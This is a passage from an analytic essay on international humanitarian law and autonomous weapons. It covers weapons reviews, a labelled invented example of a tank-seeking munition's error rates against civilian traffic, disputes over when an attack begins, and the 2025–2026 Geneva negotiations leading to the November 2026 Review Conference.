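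US policy on repeated reviews is close to the ICRC's. The US directive requires new senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The weakness of this rule is that it can be hard to judge whether a difference is substantial. Retraining a recognition system on a few thousand new images may change little, or it may cause errors with a vehicle that the old version handled well, and no one can tell which without testing. A system that keeps learning during a mission cannot meet the requirement, because no one can stop to review it, so the practical remedy is to freeze the software before launch.

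Critics object that these reviews depend on governments reviewing themselves. The Article 36 group noted in 2016 that a state need not publish its reviews or even disclose that it conducts them, and that no international body or agreed standard governs them. It counted fewer than thirty states known to have a review process. Most known review teams consisted largely of lawyers, who might lack the expertise to assess complex software. The group also found no evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service.

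A legal review can work without producing a recorded refusal, since a lawyer may persuade engineers early on to change a design so that the weapon is lawful. Secrecy would also hide most refusals. States have a reason for that secrecy, because a published review could show an enemy which disguises defeat the sensors, but it also prevents outsiders from confirming that reviews work. The Pentagon's rules are public, yet it had disclosed little about how it was carrying out its new procedure when DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported on months of questions about it.

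The Article 36 group, working with Harvard's human rights clinic, studied the regulation of medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons for ways to improve weapons reviews. Regulators in those fields use several phases of analysis, reopen approvals when new evidence of harm appears and give independent bodies a role in enforcement. A state could adopt much of this without publishing a weapon's technical details. But both the group and the ICRC believe that better reviews cannot replace international rules.

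### A worked example

The following case is invented. An army wants to buy a loitering munition for use against tanks. In tests it recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Suppose the army launches enough munitions to strike everything they classify as a tank, and that they examine each vehicle once. On average the results would be:

| Where the army uses it | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
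|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Quiet rural district | 20 | 50 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Busy road | 20 | 500 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| The same road after most tanks have left | 2 | 500 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

The munition is the same in every row. Its 2% error rate is a property of the weapon that a reviewer can measure on a test range. The share of strikes that hit civilians also depends on the traffic, which the reviewer cannot know.

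The reviewer can approve the warhead and its use in empty desert. Whether the army may also buy the munition for use on busy roads depends partly on whether the reviewer applies Schmitt's or the ICRC's standard for indiscriminate weapons. Under either standard, the figures are a reason to attach conditions. The reviewer could limit the munition to areas with no civilian traffic, or require an operator to confirm each target elsewhere. A limit of 50 civilian vehicles for every 20 tanks would keep the expected civilian share at 5%, but the law sets no such number, so the army would have to choose and defend one.

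Flight time also needs a limit. If the munitions circle and examine each vehicle five times, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, the chance of mistaking a given civilian vehicle rises to nearly 10%. On the busy road they would then hit about 48 civilian vehicles instead of 10. Real errors may not be independent. If the software always mistakes one model of excavator for a tank, examining it again doesn't increase the risk, but a single construction site could account for most of the strikes. The reviewer should therefore ask which civilian vehicles the software misidentified in testing and tie the approval to the software version tested.

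The commander must still find out what is on the road that day. A limit on traffic helps little if the last reconnaissance was before a market opened or before refugees began to leave a nearby town. The commander must also consider other weapons. If missiles that a crew aims one by one could destroy the same tanks without hitting civilian vehicles or seriously endangering the crew, the commander would have to use the missiles under the duty to take precautions. The ICRC adds that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

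Suppose no other weapon is available. The ICRC's paper describes a similar case, in which a user activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier although civilian vehicles in the area can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The paper calls this an indiscriminate attack. By that reasoning, the attack on the busy road would be unlawful however valuable the 19 tanks are. A commander might reply that the ten civilian vehicles are incidental harm, to be weighed against the tanks under the proportionality rule. Schmitt says that an operator commits a war crime by sending a system that "cannot distinguish" into an area with both civilians and military targets. But this munition classifies 98% of civilian vehicles correctly, and Schmitt holds machines to a standard of reasonableness.

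The ICRC has the better argument about the busy road. The civilians there would die because a munition struck their own vehicle, not because they were near a tank, and the commander expects this to happen about ten times. The ICRC's wording is harder to apply to the quiet district, where the commander expects one mistake in twenty strikes. Human pilots also misidentify vehicles, and a rule against every attack with a foreseeable risk of error would prohibit much of modern warfare.

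### When the attack begins

The answer also depends on what counts as the attack and when it starts. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC counts each strike as such an act, and therefore as a separate attack. It also holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, and it finds support for this in a 1996 protocol on mines. Under that protocol, several rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine, before anyone steps on it. The commander in the example would therefore have to account even for civilian vehicles that can reasonably be expected to arrive after launch. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues after launch, so the ICRC wants users to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off.

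One rival view treats everything the weapon does after activation as a single attack, which changes the proportionality assessment. The strikes on the busy road destroy 19 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. If they count as one attack, a commander can at least argue that the military advantage outweighs the civilian harm, but if each strike is a separate attack, those that hit civilian vehicles bring no military advantage. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said that military advantage must be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one concerted operation, such as munitions sent against several radars to break an air-defence system, but insists that such an attack must have defined limits. Otherwise an army could leave munitions over a district for a month and weigh all the tanks they destroyed against all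 the cars.

On another view, the attack begins only when a person or object triggers the strike. The advantage is that the law would apply to the facts at that moment, which may differ greatly from those at launch. But a commander who sent munitions over an empty road at dawn would still not have attacked anyone when refugees' cars appeared at noon. The duty to verify the target would arise only as the software matched a car to a target profile, and unless an operator was watching, no one would be there to fulfil that duty.

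## Choosing what a treaty rule attaches to: the dispute in Geneva

Commanders and reviewers have to fit autonomous weapons into rules that diplomats wrote with other weapons in mind. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met in Geneva to consider new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. Anyone drafting a rule for the group has to decide what it would apply to.

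On one reading, autonomy is a feature of a weapon, as bomblets are a feature of a cluster munition. A treaty can define the class of weapons that have this feature and ban or restrict it from production onward. On the other reading, autonomy is a way of applying force that many weapons allow. A warship's gun, for example, may fire by itself in one mode and only on its crew's command in another. A treaty would then limit when and where armed forces may use the autonomous mode, and against which targets, without restricting the gun itself.

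### Weapon, combatant or process

Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, doubted that these systems fit the category of weapons. Liu argued that weapons from the arrow to the ballistic missile have been passive tools used by humans, whereas an armed robot is a platform that carries weapons and may also decide whether to fire them. It cannot be a combatant either, because the law gives combatants humanitarian protections that make no sense for a machine. Liu placed the systems between the two categories and expected rules for weapons to regulate them only in part.

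The point about platforms is weak, since a bomber also carries weapons and nobody doubts that weapons law covers its bombs. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) finds that military doctrine generally counts the sensors, launchers and computers that a weapon needs as parts of a "weapon system", although some American manuals exclude launch platforms. Liu's other point, about decisions, is harder to dismiss, but the ICRC rejects its premise because it holds that a human always makes the decision to attack.

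In Schmitt's siege example, each autonomous system is a means of warfare and using several of them to close off a town is a method, so both readings can fit the same machines. If each system is lawful, a ban on unlawful weapons does not cover the siege. A rule against such sieges would still let states keep the systems, and it would apply equally to human gunners surrounding a town under the same orders.

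The US definition combines the two. It covers weapon systems but identifies them by a function, the ability to select and engage targets by themselves. The ICRC goes further towards the second reading. It describes a "process of applying force" that armed forces can implement with many kinds of weapons, munitions and platforms, crude or complex. Yet it also classes the systems as weapons and applies the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These positions are compatible because a process built into a machine can make it impossible to direct the machine at a specific military objective. Holding both positions commits the ICRC to wanting both kinds of rule.

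Military doctrine gives the second reading more support than the definitions do. In Sari's account of NATO's targeting procedure, selecting a target takes many steps. Political leaders decide which kinds of target are eligible. Staff then find and describe candidates, check that each is a lawful objective, rank them and approve some for attack. The crew must positively identify the target before firing. An autonomous weapon takes over only tasks near the end, such as matching an object to a target profile. People therefore still do part of the selecting, and Sari concludes that a definition should be based on how the operator and the system divide the work.

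Sari still treats the systems as weapons because they apply force directly, but he disagrees with the ICRC about verification. The duty to verify a target concerns the particular person or object the weapon will strike, so in Sari's view a commander who has approved only a category of targets cannot fully meet that duty at launch. If he is right, a treaty that regulated only the commander's decisions before launch would leave out part of what the law already requires.

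### The December 2025 text

Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States called the systems "weapons systems" throughout the draft articles they submitted in 2023. In a September 2025 working paper, the United States analysed them as weapon systems that apply force. In the last days of the 2026 session, however, delegates raised the choice between the readings mainly as a matter of drafting. The UK delegate came closest to naming the choice, saying that the group's task had been to understand what the systems' "manner of functioning" meant for the law.

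Under its 2023 mandate, the group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses both readings.

It starts from the weapon, defining a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies under this definition if a person sets the target's parameters or if a force uses it only to destroy objects.

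The first prohibition also concerns the weapon. It bans the use, in any circumstances, of a system that is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, is "inherently indiscriminate" or is otherwise incapable of lawful use. This restates existing weapons law and leaves open whether "inherently" has Schmitt's narrow meaning or the ICRC's wider one.

The next prohibition attaches to use. It forbids using a system when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of the attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. Using a munition that seeks out tanks could comply with this rule in an empty desert and violate it on a busy road a few hours later, even with the same software.

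The text then lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control. They include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. States should also confine the systems to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", be able to deactivate the systems in time or build in self-destruction, and prevent them from significantly changing their mission parameters without human intervention. Most of these measures are conditions on use, but some, such as the ability to deactivate a weapon, have to be built into its design.

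Near the end, the text requires states to hold individuals accountable for "means or methods of warfare" that involve LAWS. This wording covers Schmitt's siege without anyone having to decide whether the systems or the tactic caused the violation.

Switzerland calls the combination a two-tier approach, with prohibitions for some systems and regulation for the rest. The ICRC supports the same structure but wants stricter rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two additions. One would prohibit developing or using systems "designed or used in such a manner" that people trigger them, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses similar language but defines a mine by its design. Because the ICRC's ban includes the words "or used", it would also cover a system that was built to attack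 vehicles but that a force had reprogrammed to attack soldiers.

The other addition would restrict the systems to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC is concerned that other targets, such as a requisitioned bus, could become civilian again before the strike. It noted that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained this restriction, citing the December clause on "military objects". The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 no longer had that clause.

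### What the final session removed

The July draft was stronger than the December text in one respect. According to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, participants had complained that the December text lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft required the systems' identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also required traceability and explainability.

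The group met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), on 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers and the risk of diversion.

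Larger cuts came the next day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. Human Rights Watch separately blamed the same two states for weakening widely supported provisions.

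| Safeguard | What happened to it | At whose request |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction to military objects | In the December text, gone by the July draft | Unclear |
| Ban on making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted on 3 September | Unnamed delegations that objected to "shall" |
| Requirement that systems be predictable and reliable | Absent in December, present in July, deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |
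| Traceability and explainability | Absent in December, present in July, missing from the final report | United States and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |
| References to design and development | Missing from the final report | United States and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |

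The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The report kept the requirement of human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the law. Several of the deleted passages had attached duties to a weapon's design, reliability or sale, before anyone used it. The adopted text still defines a class of weapons, but does less to regulate them before they reach the battlefield.

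The definition changed as well. In the adopted report, the weapons and other components need only be "operating together", not functionally integrated. The definition covers any such combination that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, with loss of life as the result. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that what matters is what a system can do, not the purpose for which engineers designed it or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

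The chair also explained an exception for weapons that engage a "specific group of targets". It applies when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out the group, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to strike, the system is still a LAWS. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the two distinctions are equally hard to apply once the formation scatters.

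### Production, review and evasion

The choice of reading matters most for what happens before a war. A treaty that bans a class of weapons can also ban making, storing and selling them. If the rule concerns use, a manufacturer can argue that the munition could be used lawfully in a desert, and an exporting government has to predict how the buyer will behave. The deleted paragraph would have been a modest step, because it covered only systems that cannot be used lawfully and let states keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Very few weapons would have been in that class under Schmitt's test, but there might have been many under the ICRC's. That possibility gave states that make such weapons a reason to resist.

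A definition built on weapons has an advantage for legal reviews, because lawyers already know how to review a weapon, but the new definition may also cover other equipment. Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", although the chair said that the meaning was the same. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may assess it, and any of several weapons may strike it, in combinations that change during the fighting. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an autonomous strike. A state might then have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare on its own.

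A rule on use would direct the review towards tactics, including sieges of the kind Schmitt described. But states outside Additional Protocol I may have no duty to review methods. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, understands the adopted text as not meant to give them one, and declared before the adoption that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

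Each kind of rule can also be evaded in its own way. If a system's purpose decided its category, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by declaring that its drone was designed for use under human supervision. The capability test prevents this, because a drone that can select targets alone counts even if its manual tells the crew to confirm every strike. It is less clear whether a drone counts as "capable" if it lacks only a recognition program that its crew could install in minutes. If it does, the definition may cover a large share of modern armed drones, but if it does not, an army can stay outside the definition until war begins, simply by storing its drones and software separately.

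Another way to fall outside the definition is to put a person between the software and the weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has pointed out that the definition in the rolling text did not cover AI systems that only recommend targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. A human must act before such a system has any physical effect. But Sari notes that the operator can end up only confirming what the software proposes, and then the danger to civilians may be much the same as with an autonomous weapon. A rule on the use of force could cover both kinds of system. The deleted provision on human review of AI-identified targets came closest to such a rule. Read strictly, it would also have severely restricted weapons that find their own targets after launch, which may be why it met such resistance.

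Rules on use have their own weakness because outsiders can rarely check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles in a depot, but they cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether it was in autonomous mode, what area its crew had set, or whether anyone was watching the screen. Without records from the state that launched the drone, they may be unable to distinguish an unlawful autonomous strike from a human mistake.

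### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW. It recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. That number passed 70 during the March 2026 session. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its latest count of treaty supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

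Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave too much to each government. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and that another mandate merely for discussion would resolve nothing. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027 and accepted the July draft as a starting point, even though it lacked the ICRC's two additions. Human Rights Watch was unhappy with the September cuts, but in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) it judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation. Shortly before the conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

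In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reports for Reuters that the United States considers the conduct of warfare already governed by IHL and prefers something closer to guidelines. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Turkey support that position. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep human control. Turkey joined the September consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and opposed using them as the basis for a binding instrument.

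The case for relying on existing law is strong for outright prohibitions. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a treaty that repeated this would change little. The case is much weaker on questions the law leaves unsettled, such as how often a weapon may mistake a car for a tank, or whether a month of strikes is one attack. States that rely on general rules can answer these to suit their own weapons. The ICRC's proposals would avoid some of these questions by excluding people and ordinary vehicles as targets.

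Supporters of a treaty are unlikely to get the limits they most want in a text that needs American and Russian consent. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW for a similar reason, and neither the United States nor Russia joined it.

The Review Conference did not resolve the matter. On 21 November, the Swiss law professor Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They extended the work to 2028 and left open whether the resulting instrument would have legal force.
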